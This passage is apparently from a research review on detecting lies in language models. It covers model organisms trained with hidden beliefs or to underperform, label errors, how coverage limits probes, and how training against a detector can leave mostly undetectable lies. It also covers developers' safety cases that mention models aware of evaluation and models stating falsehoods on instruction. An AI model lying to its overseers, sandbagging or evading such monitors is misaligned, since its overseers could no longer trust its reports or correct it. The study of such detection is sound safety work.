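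One reply is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Strategic lies are a subset of these, and for many factual claims researchers can establish what the model believes by checking that it answers consistently and acts accordingly. Smith and colleagues think this is promising, but point out that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs cause similar problems for this simpler target. It also includes statements that deceive nobody. EleutherAI gives the example of a model that says Ankara is in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. By this definition, the last answer is a lie. The definition also misses some deception, since an agent that misleads its user by leaving out a failed test may not assert anything false.

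Another reply is to verify the beliefs more carefully. Cooney and colleagues tested their model organisms on new tasks that required the hidden belief but didn't ask about it. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, and on 94% of new questions the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming. An earlier model, which other researchers had trained to believe that the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of verification is circular. Researchers can prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says only if they already have some way of detecting the lie, so their tests exclude the lies that are hardest to detect.

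The censored models don't depend on artificial training, and their occasional correct answers show that they have at least some of the suppressed knowledge. Those answers are good evidence that the models can produce the truth, but weaker evidence that a particular false answer was a lie when the model gave it.

Label errors also limit what a detector's score can show. If a random fraction e of the labels in each class of a balanced test is wrong, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 1 − e. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second model reviewed them. If a quarter of the final labels were still wrong, even a perfect detector would score about 0.75, close to what they found on new types of lie. But random errors cannot fully explain that result, because the detectors could hardly have reached 0.95 on familiar types if errors were equally common there. Systematic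 errors are harder to rule out. A detector could learn to treat agreement with the user as lying, score well wherever the labels follow that rule, and fail elsewhere.

### How much coverage matters

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of the kinds of lie it covers and 5% of the kinds it doesn't. If a share u of all lies is uncovered, the overall detection rate is

0.95(1 − u) + 0.05u = 0.95 − 0.9u

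The last column of the table shows how much evidence an absence of alarms provides. Its values are based on a 10% prior probability that the model is lying about its goals, a single tested statement and a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Uncovered share of lies | Lies caught | Probability that the model is lying, given no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 77% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 9.6% |

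If all lies about goals are uncovered, an absence of alarms lowers the probability only from 10% to 9.6%. A test set of only covered lies would still show 95% detection, whatever its size. The 5% detection rate for uncovered lies is illustrative, but it matches the earlier estimate for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on trained lies.

Asking the model more questions helps only if the probe's failures are independent. If the probe has an independent 5% chance of catching each lie, it has a 64% chance of catching at least one of 20. But if it misses a lie because the model uses a different direction from the one the probe reads, it will probably miss the next 19 for the same reason.

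Training against the detector can also increase the uncovered share of lies. Suppose 20% of a model's lies are uncovered, the detector catches 95% of covered lies and 5% of uncovered ones, and training eliminates exactly the lies it catches. Of every 100 original lies, 4 covered and 19 uncovered ones would survive. The detector would catch only about 21% of these 23 lies. After a second round of the same training, it would catch about 6% of those that remained. Real training would change the model less neatly, but a detector's score before training is a poor guide to its score afterwards.

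Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors that require very different coverage. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and a moderate signal is useful even if it reflects general misbehaviour. Under the strong hope, a detector can support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They conclude that current detectors cannot support the strong hope. The argument they sketch for such claims also requires that models do not make their lies easier to detect during evaluation, and that researchers' attempts to defeat the detector exert at least as much pressure as training the most capable models does. In their own experiments, they did not train any model to evade the detectors.

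### How one developer uses internal evidence

Anthropic's published safety case for its models combines evidence from model internals with several other kinds. Its Risk Report of February 2026 lists "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside evaluations of sabotage ability, tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, and exercises with model organisms. The sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, also includes interpretability work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus report and describes one of the report's main claims as drawing on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and external testing.

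An argument like this is closer to the weak hope, because the other evidence would remain if an honesty probe proved unreliable. But listing the kinds of evidence does not show how much each one contributes, and different kinds can fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognised tests might behave well in both the simulated scenarios and the external ones.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats honesty mainly as behaviour. It reports tests for invented facts, false premises and lying under pressure, including MASK, and discusses the model's internals separately. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic monitored the model's internals on post-training transcripts using features for deception, reward hacking, awareness of being evaluated and distress. Monitoring several concepts does not depend on a single honesty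 direction, but each feature still has to work on kinds of deception not used to identify it.

A later system card shows why the kind of dishonesty matters. In it, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that call for statements it knows to be false. The company's monitoring found no long-horizon strategic deception. These findings are compatible because agreeing to a prompt's false claim is different from pursuing a hidden plan. The second finding is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring would have caught such deception.
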